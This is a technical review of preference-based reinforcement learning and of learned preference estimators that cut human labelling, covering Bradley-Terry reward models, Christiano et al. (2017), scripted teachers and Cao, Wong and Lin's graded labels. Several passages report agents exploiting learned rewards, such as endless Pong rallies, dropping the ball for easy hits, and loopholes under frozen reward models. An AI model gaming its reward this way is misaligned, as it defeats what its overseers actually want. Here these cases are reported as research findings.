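# Learned estimators of human preference as a way to cut human labelling in preference-based reinforcement learning

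## Learning from comparisons, and what an estimator can replace

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a chatbot, from judgements about which of two pieces of its behaviour is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011. It adds that many writers use the name interchangeably with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the term familiar from work on language models. Collecting judgements from people is slow and expensive, so a line of research from 2017 to the present has tried to reduce the number needed by training a model on the first human judgements to predict later ones.

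### Why compare at all

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives an observation at each step, such as the joint angles of a robot or the last few frames of a video game. Its policy, today usually a neural network, picks an action. The environment then returns a number, the reward, which is the agent's only information about what the task is. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted a little.

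For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that reward down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear what that function should be. A rough substitute is risky because training finds whatever behaviour scores well, even if it is not the behaviour people wanted. In *PEBBLE* (Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel, 2021), a simulated walker earned the maximum of its hand-written reward while hopping on one leg.

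Could a person simply hand out the rewards? The arithmetic is hopeless. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari agents for 50 million timesteps, and their contractors took 3 to 5 seconds over an average query. One judgement per timestep at that speed comes to between 150 and 250 million seconds, or roughly 21 to 35 years of full-time work for a single run of a single game. (Their queries were comparisons of short clips, but they found that judging single moments was hardly any faster.)

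What they did instead was to ask rarely, and to ask for comparisons. The unit of comparison is the segment, a short stretch of the agent's observations and actions:

$$\sigma = \big((o_0, a_0), (o_1, a_1), \ldots, (o_{k-1}, a_{k-1})\big)$$

The labeller watches two segments as video clips, each a second or two long in the 2017 work, and picks the better one, calls a tie, or declines to judge the pair, which is then left out of the data. This judgement is a human label. Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores such as marks out of ten because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing.

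With language models, the two segments become two answers to the same prompt, and the difficulty is the same. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) names two main problems with preference data: collecting it is expensive and operationally complex, and the answers people judge need to come from the model in training, so old labels become outdated. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) also treats data collection as a critical bottleneck.

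### From labels to a reward

A label is attached to a pair, while the agent needs a number at every step. The reward model bridges the gap. It is a learned function, usually a neural network, that gives each step a score $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$, and training fits it so that the scores explain the labels. For that it needs an assumption about how scores turn into choices, and nearly everyone uses the one Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $R(A)$ for the sum of the scores over segment $A$. Then the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is

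$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

which is a logistic function of the difference between the two sums. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who wins.

If the scores of $A$ sum to 3 and those of $B$ sum to 1, for example, the difference is 2, and $1/(1 + e^{-2})$ is about 0.88. The reward model in effect predicts that a person will choose $A$ about 88% of the time.

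Training then compares this prediction with the actual label by means of the cross-entropy loss. Let $\mu_A$ be 1 if the person chose $A$, 0 if the person chose $B$, and 0.5 for a tie. The loss on the pair is

$$L = -\big[\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + (1 - \mu_A) \log P(B \succ A)\big]$$

and its slope with respect to the score difference $R(A) - R(B)$ works out as simply $P(A \succ B) - \mu_A$, the predicted probability minus the label. A negative slope means that training will widen A's lead, a positive one that training will shrink it.

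| Label for the pair | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.13 | −0.12 |
| B is better | 2.13 | +0.88 |
| Tie | 1.13 | +0.38 |

A label that agrees with a confident prediction barely changes the reward model, while one that contradicts the prediction causes a large update. That update is useful if the label is right but harmful if it is wrong.

Any model built on this formula inherits its assumptions. Predictions depend only on the difference between the segments' total scores, so if the segments have equal length, adding the same constant to the score of every step changes no prediction, and the labels cannot determine where zero lies. The sum gives the end of a segment the same weight as its beginning. The formula also fixes how noisy people's choices are. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a common extension that multiplies the scores by a rationality coefficient $\beta$, which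 the plain version sets to 1 for everybody. When $\beta$ is zero, the labeller chooses at random, and when it is large, the labeller almost always picks the option with the higher score.

### The loop

Reward learning and policy training take turns, or run side by side, in a loop.

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the system stores what it did.
2. The system draws pairs of segments from that store, and a person compares them.
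3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the labels so far, by lowering the cross-entropy loss.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, using the reward model's scores in place of a true reward.

The agent then acts again, somewhat differently, and its new behaviour may be unlike anything in the labelled pairs. This distribution shift makes it a poor plan to collect all the labels in a single batch at the start. Kaufmann and colleagues note another problem. People label whole comparisons, but the function fitted to those labels is then used as a reward for training, and a model that predicts the comparisons well may still lead to a poor policy.

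Several later label-saving systems build on PEBBLE, a version of this loop, and change only how the reward model learns. In PEBBLE, the agent first trains without a task, to visit as wide a variety of states as it can, so that the first pairs a person sees differ more than those from a random policy would. It then learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, which means it can reuse stored experience instead of discarding it after each update. Because the stored rewards come from an outdated reward model, PEBBLE recomputes all of them each time the model changes. The authors call this relabelling, though it creates no new preference labels. On simulated locomotion tasks, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward, using 1,400 comparisons from a program standing in for the human. When the authors did the judging themselves, to teach new behaviours, they needed 50 to 200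 comparisons.

### The teacher in the experiments is usually a program

That program is a scripted teacher, or synthetic oracle. It prefers whichever segment collected more of the task's true reward, which the agent never sees. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, describes two advantages of using such a program. It answers at once, whereas testing many algorithms with real people would take far too long. Researchers can also measure exactly how well the trained agent does by using the true reward, which they don't have when the preferences come from real people.

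A perfect teacher is unrealistic, so B-Pref also includes teachers with faults, each made by a small change to the ideal program. One chooses at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Another flips 10% of its answers, and a short-sighted one gives more weight to the end of the segment. Others declare a tie when the two totals are close, or skip a pair in which neither segment shows anything good. Ties and skips did no harm and sometimes helped. On a hard four-legged walking task, they helped more than perfect answers did. Wrong answers often made both PEBBLE and the older method perform considerably worse.

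It is doubtful that even the faulty scripted teachers resemble people. In the experiments of *Preference Transformer* (2023), which proposes a reward model with a different architecture, the baseline methods did better with scripted teachers than with human ones on some easy tasks, and the paper warns that results from scripted teachers can mislead. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports that one baseline did much worse when a script replaced the people, and concludes that the two sorts of preference are not interchangeable. Scripted teachers can therefore make a method look better or worse than it would with people. Their results also call for caution because a scripted teacher adds up a reward step by step, as the usual reward model assumes, and people may not judge that way. In experiments that use a script, the "human labels" saved are calls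 to a program.

### Where a learned model can stand in

The reward model already replaces a lot of human work. At step 4 of the loop it scores every moment of behaviour, though people will watch almost none of it. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that this is a form of semi-supervised learning, which means learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The labelled episodes train the reward model, and the unlabelled ones still train the policy. In 2017 this alone reduced the human work to several hundred comparisons on simulated robots.

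Any further saving in human labelling has to come from step 2, the comparing. If a person has labelled only part of a batch, a model can fill in the missing labels. It can also label new pairs as the agent produces them, so that the person can stop labelling while the loop continues. Or the model can just choose which pairs the person labels. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the labels and sent people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. Deferral combines labelling and choosing, with the model labelling the pairs it is confident about and passing the doubtful ones to a person or another trusted labeller. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of deferral.

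The model that does this labelling is a preference estimator, which is any model that has learned from earlier preference labels and predicts the label for a new pair. A reward model scores each timestep of a single segment, whereas a preference estimator compares two segments and predicts which is preferred, as a label or a probability. It may not represent how good either segment is on its own. Training the policy in step 4 of the loop requires a score at every timestep, so a separate estimator cannot do it. The estimator only supplies labels, from which a reward model must then learn.

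One network can both estimate reward and predict preference labels, though. A reward model's estimates are summed over each of two segments, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the two sums into a predicted label. Christiano and colleagues describe their own reward estimate as a "preference-predictor" in this sense. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022), which builds on PEBBLE, uses the reward model's predictions as additional training labels for the same model. Ghosh and colleagues also build on PEBBLE but keep two models. A vision-language embedding model, which places pictures and text in a common space, labels each pair according to which segment's images lie closer to a written description of the task. A separate reward model learns from those labels.

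Labels derived from a single set of scores can never form a cycle in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. A separate estimator that takes both segments together as input could produce such cycles, but it can also use inputs or earlier training that the reward model lacks.

A label from any preference estimator is a machine label. It is also a pseudo-label if the model that produced it then trains on it, as in SURF. Ghosh and colleagues' labels are not pseudo-labels, because the embedding model produces them and a separate reward model learns from them.

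### What can a predicted label add?

A predicted label seems to add nothing to the human labels behind it. If an estimator starts from scratch and learns from a hundred human labels, its predictions on ten thousand new pairs follow from those labels, the new pairs and its designers' choices, without any new input from the person.

For the pair with scores of 3 and 1, using the reward model's own prediction, 0.88, as the label gives a slope of 0.88 − 0.88 = 0, so training changes nothing. Rounding the prediction up to a firm "A is better" gives a slope of 0.88 − 1 = −0.12. Training then increases A's lead and makes the model more confident, with no new evidence of what the person wants. If the person would have chosen B, training has reinforced a mistake.

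Machine labels may still help. Park and colleagues describe pseudo-labelling as a form of entropy minimisation, which pushes the model towards confident predictions on unlabelled data, and they credit this principle with much of the success of recent semi-supervised learning. Any new information then comes from the unlabelled behaviour itself. The unlabelled pairs show how behaviour falls into kinds, and the person's few labels show which kinds are good. Rounding the model's predictions to labels helps if its confident predictions are mostly right, which has to be tested and may not hold.

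Information can also come from outside the loop. Kaufmann and colleagues imagine a language model that learns to complete a sentence about a man who is angry that his vacuum robot broke a vase. Such a model has learned something about what people like before anyone labels a pair. An estimator with this kind of training can add a good deal, but part of its contribution comes from that earlier training, which a count of the labels collected for the new task doesn't include.

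A third possibility is that the machine labels add little, and the gain comes from using the limited human labels on the pairs where they make the most difference. Telling these explanations apart requires a control run with the same human labels, chosen in the same way, and no machine labels.

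## A reward model trained on a few hundred comparisons (Christiano et al., 2017)

In the system that Christiano and colleagues built in 2017, a person or a script answers every query, and no labels come from a learned estimator. It is still a demanding baseline for later methods that add such labels, because it needs only a few hundred labels for a simulated robot and a few thousand for an Atari game. Christiano and colleagues report that people judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

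### Three processes and three networks

The three steps of the loop (training the policy, collecting comparisons and refitting the reward model) run at the same time, without waiting for one another. Because the reward changes as the agent learns from it, the paper uses policy-gradient algorithms, which others had used successfully on problems with changing rewards. It uses advantage actor-critic (A2C) for the games and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the robots.

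The clips lasted 1.5 seconds for robots and 1.7 seconds for games. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame, while very short clips took people a while to understand. Christiano et al. therefore looked for the shortest length at which judging time grew linearly with clip length.

The reward model is an ensemble of three small networks. Each trains on its own sample of the labels, drawn with replacement and as large as the full set, so some labels repeat and others are left out. The system rescales the three outputs and averages them. For each network, it also holds out 1/e of the labels, or about 37%, to detect overfitting. (Such a sample also misses 1/e of the labels on average.) With 700 labels, each network therefore learns from about 440 at most. An adjustable penalty on large weights keeps the loss on the held-out labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times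 the training loss.

The fitting also allows for slips. Under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, people almost never choose a clip that is much worse, whereas real labellers make mistakes at some constant rate, however obvious the answer. The authors assume a 10% chance that any given answer is random. Half of all random answers are right by luck, so Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, write the corrected probability as

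$$P_e(A \succ B) = 0.9\,P(A \succ B) + 0.05$$

which always stays between 0.05 and 0.95. The change matters most where the reward model is confident. Take a pair whose scores differ by 2, and a label that contradicts the prediction. The slope of the loss is 0.60, where the plain formula gives 0.88. If the scores differ by 6, the plain slope is almost 1 and the corrected one is 0.04. In effect, training writes off a label that flatly contradicts a very confident prediction as a slip. That protects the reward model from careless labellers, but it gives a confidently wrong reward model the same protection from correct ones.

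For each pair it will send to the person, the system draws ten candidate pairs, taken from the agent's latest behaviour according to the conference version. It then sends the pairs on which the three networks' predictions vary most. If all three networks put the chance that A is better than B at 0.5, the variance is zero and the system skips the pair. Predictions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 have the same average but a variance of about 0.11, so that pair is a good candidate to send.

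Labelling starts before the agent has learned anything. On the robots, a quarter of all comparisons show a policy with random initial settings, and on Atari the first 500 do. After that the rate falls. For the games it is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5 \times 10^6}{T + 5 \times 10^6}$$

where $T$ is the number of frames so far, so it has halved by 5 million frames and is down to an eleventh by 50 million. The idea is to have a decent reward model early and still keep some labels for behaviour that appears late. For the same reason, the Atari reward model trains only on the latest 3,000 labels.

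Christiano et al. also kept the agent from getting information about the task in other ways. A simulated robot's episode often ends when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling matters, so they replaced such endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. In the games, they blacked out the score.

### Where it matched the true reward, and where it failed

On eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, Christiano et al. compared 700 human queries with 350, 700 and 1,400 scripted ones, and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, though training was less stable. With 1,400, they surprisingly did slightly better. Christiano et al. suggest that the learned reward may be easier to learn from because it also gives credit to behaviour that usually comes just before a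 high reward. The conference version adds two other possible explanations, a change in the relative scale of the rewards and a side effect of the bonus that keeps the policy's choices varied.

Atari was harder, and Christiano et al. used 5,500 human queries on each of seven games. The paper lists 350, 700 and 1,400 labels for the scripted runs, but these figures were apparently carried over from the robot experiments, since the results it discusses use 3,300. Ibarz et al. list the 2017 scores for every game except Space Invaders. These appear to be the scripted results, because the human labels did far better on Enduro.

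| Game | Score with 3,300 labels | Score with 5,500 labels | Against training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | Matches or comes close |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | Matches or comes close |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | Gets near, more slowly |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 | Gets near, more slowly |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | Never matches |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | Hard to learn with either |

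Extra labels made a big difference in Qbert, some difference in Seaquest and none in the other four games. In at least two of those four, the agent seems to be the weak point. When Ibarz and colleagues ran a similar set-up with another learning algorithm, deep Q-learning, their agent scored 1,400 on Enduro with 3,400 labels and 100 on Breakout with 6,800. It scored only 3,000 to 4,000 on BeamRider, though.

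The Qbert agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano et al. suspect that short clips of the game are confusing to judge. Three of the paper's authors, Leike, Martic and Legg, say more bluntly in *Learning through human feedback* (2017), on DeepMind's website, that in a couple of games "like Qbert and Breakout it failed to work at all".

Christiano et al. also taught agents behaviours for which no reward existed, and did the labelling themselves. Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, learned to do backflips and land upright each time. This took 900 queries, less than an hour of human time, and about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that writing a backflip reward by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged simulated robot, learned to run on one leg from 800 queries.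 A driving agent in Enduro learned to keep level with other cars, instead of passing them, from about 1,300 queries, though changes in the background confused it.

### People against scripts

On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient. On most of the games, they did as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and 5,500 human labels often did about as well as 3,300 scripted ones (40% fewer). Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels did worse because of labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors working on the same run, and the contractors' uneven pace, which concentrated the labels in narrow parts of the game.

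These ratios are less reliable than they look, because each human result comes from a single run, while the scripted results average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. In addition, an author did the labelling for two of the robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short.

Human labels performed best on Ant, a four-legged robot, and on Enduro. For Ant, the labellers were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped the agent learn to move. The hand-written reward had a similar bonus that worked less well. In Enduro, an agent acting at random hardly ever passes a car, so the game's score gives it almost nothing to learn from. The labellers gave it credit for any progress towards passing one, and with their labels the agent beat the same algorithm trained on the score.

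In both cases people rewarded something other than the score that happened to be easier to learn from, which doesn't show that they judge more accurately than a script. Rewarding something else can just as easily make the agent play worse. Ibarz and colleagues, who gave their agents recorded human play as well as preference labels, found human labels better than scripted ones in only one game of nine, BeamRider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, the labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes did best by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they punished deaths, which the game's score doesn't, and the agent became passive. Plain mistakes mattered less, since errors at the 5% to 10% rate that Ibarz and colleagues measured had little effect in most games. That rate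 is close to the 5% implied by the assumption that 10% of answers are random.

The Ant result also shows that a count of labels leaves out part of the human input. Some of that input reached the reward model through the contractors' written guides, which ranked the criteria for judging each robot, including tiebreakers. The contractors also had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it.

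### Why the labels have to keep coming

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" includes ablations, experiments that remove or change one component at a time. All of them used scripted labels, 700 on the robots and about 5,500 on Atari. The most important ablation collected all the labels at the start of training.

In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any. It played extremely long rallies, repeating the same sequence of moves. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, because a reward model fitted to early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong agent presumably misses the ball often and seldom scores, so its clips would show what losing a point looks like and little else. A reward model that had learned only to penalise misses would give an endless rally the maximum reward.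 Leike and colleagues describe the same failure as overprediction, where the reward model gives too high a score to situations on which it has had no feedback.

A frozen reward model can fail even when its labels come from every stage of training. Ibarz and colleagues took such reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new agents on them. This should have been easier than learning alongside an unfinished reward model, but the new agents did not do significantly better in any of the nine games. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because they found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed. A new agent plays the game differently and can reach situations that the old labels never covered. While people are still labelling, a loophole appears in the clips once the agent uses it often, and they can mark those clips down.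 Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models.

The exact labelling schedule seems to matter much less. Lee and colleagues compared constant, falling and rising label rates in PEBBLE, using a perfect scripted teacher, and found no big gain from varying the rate on most tasks. Anything that replaces the human labeller must still judge well when the agent does something new, which is harder than being accurate on the pairs already labelled.

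Two other ablations changed the form of the question. On the robot tasks, a reward model fitted to comparisons did much better than one fitted to the true total reward of each segment, even though those totals contain more information. Christiano et al. attribute this to the widely varying scale of the rewards, which makes the totals hard to predict. On Atari, where they had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither version was consistently better. Replacing clips with single frames on the robot tasks lowered performance so much that matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons.

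### Does disagreement pick good questions?

Christiano and colleagues call their query rule a crude approximation to choosing the most informative query, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues dropped it a year later after finding that it did not improve on random choice and that the ensemble slowed the reward model's updates.

Choosing queries by ensemble disagreement has done better in other studies. On a simulated four-legged robot, Lee and colleagues found that both disagreement and a simpler rule, the entropy of a single network's prediction, beat random choice, even though more of the pairs they selected were ties. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) tested disagreement on fixed datasets, where the agent collects no new behaviour. In a small maze, 15 queries produced a policy that came close to one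 trained on the true reward for a million steps. Across the paper's tasks, ensemble disagreement did at least as well as random queries and often much better. Measuring uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a single network takes less computation, but it often did worse than random queries.

More recent work has found limited benefit from choosing pairs by uncertainty. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from several teachers with different preferences, picked the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed and did only modestly better than random choice. The amount of behaviour in each query mattered significantly more. For language models, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared random choice with a two-stage rule based on uncertainty and reward margins, at equal budgets, and found random choice hard to beat.

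One reason that choosing queries by ensemble disagreement is so unreliable may be that the ensemble isn't varied enough. *PB$^2$* (2025) observed that reward ensembles lose their diversity quickly, and networks that agree can all be wrong about the same pair. *UBP2* (2026) argues that the usual selection rules search small local batches of candidates and mostly ignore how good the behaviour is, so they can choose queries about differences that don't help the agent. That explanation would fit the good results on fixed datasets, where all the behaviour is available from the start, but no experiment here isolates the cause.

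Methods also differ on which uncertain pairs should be labelled. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) treats near-ties as the most informative pairs to query. *AERO* (2026) uses ensemble disagreement to decide which comparisons go to a trusted labeller and which get machine labels, but it drops pairs with a predicted preference between about 0.29 and 0.71, on the view that they are inherently ambiguous and more labels wouldn't settle them. Because the query rule can harm results or improve them substantially, any control run without machine labels has to use the same rule.

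### Was there anything left to save?

The longer version of the 2017 paper claims that further cuts in labelling were "already hitting diminishing returns", because computing cost about as much as the labels. The claim, which the conference version omits, is based on a footnote about a single Atari run. A day on a virtual machine with 16 processors and one Nvidia K80 graphics card cost about $25, and 5,000 labels, roughly five hours of work at the US minimum wage, cost about $36.

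The computing figure is realistic. Rahtz (2018) rebuilt the system in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* and found machines with the same card at $0.85 to $1.20 an hour, or $20 to $29 a day. The labour figure is a little low because it allows 3.6 seconds per label and no breaks. At the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues used in their estimates, the same work takes 6.7 hours and costs about $48.

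By the paper's figures, a run cost $61, with $36 going to human labels and $25 to everything else. The reward model had already reduced the human work about a thousandfold, and a perfect replacement for the labeller could have cut the remaining cost by a factor of 2.4 at most. In that sense the claim was fair. But labels were still the larger part of the cost, and halving their number would have saved 30% of the total.

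Computing and labelling costs have both fallen since then for simulated robots. Computing is cheaper than it was in 2017, and PEBBLE taught new behaviours with 50 to 200 comparisons, which take at most 16 minutes at 750 an hour, or about $2 at the 2017 wage. For language models, both costs are far higher than in the Atari example, because the networks are much larger and a labeller has to read two answers instead of glancing at two clips. The 2017 ratio is therefore little guide to the costs for language models. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* still calls human preference labels expensive and time-consuming in 2026.

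Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, say that the cost and complexity of studies with real users often lead researchers to use synthetic feedback instead. At $36 a run, wages alone would hardly deter them. Finding people, instructing them and keeping them available while the agent trains is harder, and unstable training means doing so for more runs. Rahtz found that settings he had thought were fine worked in only one run out of three on a toy task, and each repeat with live labelling needs a person again. In 2017, Leike and colleagues wrote that the number of comparisons per task, then several hundred to several thousand, would have to fall before the method could handle real-world problems.

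Ibarz and colleagues made an early attempt to reduce human labelling. Using recorded human play typically halved the human time needed for a given level of performance. They also generated labels automatically by pairing clips of the human player with clips of the agent from before it was trained on preferences, and marking the human's as better. This helped in three games that are hard to explore but hurt in Breakout, where the human had played badly. They also tried to learn from unlabelled behaviour with a leading semi-supervised technique of the time. It barely reduced the number of labels needed and made training less stable, and they couldn't tell whether the cause was Atari's graphics or reward learning in general.

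## A regression model that fills in part of the labels (Cao, Wong and Lin, 2020)

Ibarz and colleagues generated labels automatically by a fixed rule that always preferred the human player's clip. In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) kept the 2017 loop but made each label a grade between 0 and 1. They trained a small regression model on the first grades of a run and used it to predict the rest. They report that on simulated robots the model can supply up to 30% of the labels without much loss of reward.

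Cao, Wong and Lin call this model a "human-demonstration estimator". The name is confusing because a demonstration in reinforcement learning is usually a recording of someone doing the task, and this method uses none. The model is an ordinary preference estimator, and a separate reward model learns from its labels.

### What the grades measure

Cao and colleagues object that a label of win, loss or tie leaves out how strongly a person prefers the winner. They want people to be able to enter a value such as 0.87 for a mild preference.

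The cross-entropy loss works with such grades without modification, but a grade can reverse the effect of a win. If the reward model gives A an 88% chance of being preferred, training on a firm "A is better" label widens A's lead. With a grade of 0.65 for A, the slope of the loss with respect to that lead is 0.88 − 0.65 = +0.23, so training shrinks the lead even though A won.

In the experiments, the grades come from a formula (Algorithm 1 in the paper) that uses the segments' true rewards.

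1. Put the rewards of all the segments, left and right, into one list and sort it.
2. Take the value a tenth of the way up the list as $R_{\min}$ and the value nine tenths of the way up as $R_{\max}$, so that freak rewards don't distort the scale.
3. Find the segment in the pair with the higher reward, and place that reward on a scale from 0 at $R_{\min}$ to 1 at $R_{\max}$, cutting off anything outside.
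4. Add half of the result to 0.5 if the left segment won, or subtract it if the right one did. Equal rewards get 0.5.

In symbols, with $R_{\text{win}}$ for the winner's reward,

$$\hat R_{\text{win}} = \max\left(0, \min\left(\frac{R_{\text{win}} - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}},\, 1\right)\right), \qquad \hat z = 0.5 \pm 0.5\,\hat R_{\text{win}}$$

The loser's reward helps to decide who won and then drops out. Suppose the two bounds are 0 and 100, and the left segment wins each time:

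| Left | Right | Gap | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 75 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 80 | 5 | 75 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 5 | 25 | 0.65 |
| 0 | −60 | 60 | 0.50 |

A narrow win between two good segments gets a high grade, a clear win between two poor ones gets a low grade, and the last pair counts as a tie although the left segment was far better. The grade measures how good the winner is and doesn't depend on the gap. This fits one of Cao, Wong and Lin's examples, in which the left segment is better than the right one but not perfect. But they also claim that the grade shows how much better the chosen segment is, which it doesn't. A grade based on the gap would rank the two wins in the opposite order. For example, expressing the gap as a share of the range and adding half of it to 0.5 would give 0.53 for 80 over 75 and 0.63 for 30 over 5.

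The scale also depends on the other segments in the list. If the agent improves until the bounds are 50 and 150, the value assigned to the win of 80 over 75 falls from 0.90 to 0.65.

A Bradley-Terry reward model can't satisfy all such grades at once. Suppose three segments are worth 80, 75 and 30. The grade of 0.90 for 80 over 75 requires a score difference of ln 9, or 2.20, and the grade of 0.875 for 75 over 30 requires 1.95. The difference between the first and last segments should then be 4.15, but that pair's grade is also 0.90, which requires 2.20. Training on the three pairs equally would give predictions of about 84%, 82% and 96%, in that order. The compromise is harmless here, and even improves on the grades by favouring 80 over 30 more strongly than 80 over 75.

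More importantly for the experiments, the grade reveals the winner's exact reward. With bounds of 0 and 100, a grade of 0.90 means that the winner earned 80. A plain comparison doesn't reveal this, so a graded label provides more information than a plain one, a difference that a count of labels doesn't show.

### Who gave the labels

The paper is unclear about whether people did any of the labelling. Cao and colleagues write that they assume a human who always picks the segment with the higher reward, and that they mimic this human with a synthetic oracle. But they next describe the grade as "collected from the human" on the basis of Algorithm 1. A person watching clips could not carry out Algorithm 1, because it needs the true rewards of every segment in the list.

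An earlier version of the paper, *Human Preference Scaling with Demonstrations For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, provides some evidence that people supplied the labels. It describes an interface in which a user sees two clips and enters a preference. However, the interface also displays the rewards, so even a person's answers would not have been independent of them. That version does not give the number of labellers or mention any instructions to them. Running every labelled setting once on all five tasks would have needed about 29,400 labels, or 39 hours of work at the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed.

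The code is public as *RLHPS*, under the account kaichiuwong. Its description doesn't settle the question either, but it matches the opening of *rl-teacher* almost word for word. *Gathering human feedback* explains that OpenAI released *rl-teacher*, an open-source version of the 2017 system, with a web page for labelling. The instructions for *rl-teacher* include a command that trains a hopping robot on 1,400 labels computed from the task's built-in reward, the same number of labels that Cao and colleagues used. In a separate mode, a person labels the clips by picking the better one or clicking "Can't tell". This mode has no way to enter a grade, so Cao and colleagues would have had to add one.

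The paper never states it outright, but a scripted teacher therefore most likely gave all the labels it counts as human inputs, so "teacher labels" is a safer name for them.

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* compared scripted labels with labels from a crowd on three simulated tasks (standing, walking and running). The scripted labels were a good proxy in some circumstances, and agents trained on the two sets could perform similarly even where the labels often disagreed. This is mildly reassuring about using scripted labels for plain comparisons of walking robots, but much less so for grades, because a person asked how strongly they prefer one clip has no reason to report the winner's position between two percentiles.

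*Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* challenges a more basic assumption, that people judge a segment only by the reward it collects. It proposes that they judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available decisions. A robot that begins a segment on its back and gets up well may collect little reward but have low regret. Algorithm 1 would count that segment as poor, though a person might well prefer it.

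### The estimator

Cao, Wong and Lin split the database of graded pairs into a training part and a testing part, either 70% and 30% or 50% and 50%. They train a regression model on the first part and replace the grades in the second with its predictions.

They tried two kinds of regression. Linear regression predicts the grade as a weighted sum of the numbers that describe a segment, with the weights chosen to make the squared errors as small as possible:

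$$\min_{w} \sum_{n} \big(\hat z_n - w \cdot \sigma_n\big)^2$$

Support vector regression (SVR) ignores errors smaller than a set size $\varepsilon$ and fits the flattest function it can within that tolerance. Cao, Wong and Lin used it with a radial basis function kernel, which makes each prediction depend on how close the new segment is to the training segments. This lets the model fit curves that a weighted sum of the inputs would miss.

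In the formula, Cao and colleagues define $\sigma_n$ as the preferred segment of the pair. The winner is a natural input because Algorithm 1 computes the size of the grade from the winner alone, but nobody knows which segment of a new pair is preferred until a labeller compares them. The formula may be shorthand for a program that takes both segments. If the program does need the winner, someone still has to compare every pair and the estimator saves no comparisons.

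It also isn't clear how the authors divided the pairs. They describe predicting later grades from "the initial human inputs", which suggests that the teacher labelled first and the estimator afterwards. In that case the estimator had to judge a more skilled agent than the one it had learned from, and Christiano and colleagues had already found that labels from the start of training could be a poor guide to what came later. A random split would have made the predictions easier and the reported errors lower than they would be in real use.

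Whatever the split, the reward model trained on every prediction, with no confidence threshold and no deferral of doubtful pairs.

### Five simulated robots

Cao, Wong and Lin trained agents on five MuJoCo tasks (Walker, Hopper, Swimmer, Ant and Cheetah) for 30 million timesteps. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far one update can move the policy. They also ran PPO on the true reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and a version of the 2017 method with plain labels.

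Graded labels did better than plain ones in nearly every task. In Walker, the agent trained with 1,400 graded labels finished about 1,000 points above the one trained on plain labels and about 1,500 above PPO trained on the true reward. In Cheetah, the agent trained on graded labels scored about 4,000 points, compared with 3,000 to 3,500 for the other two methods. In Hopper, all the methods finished level.

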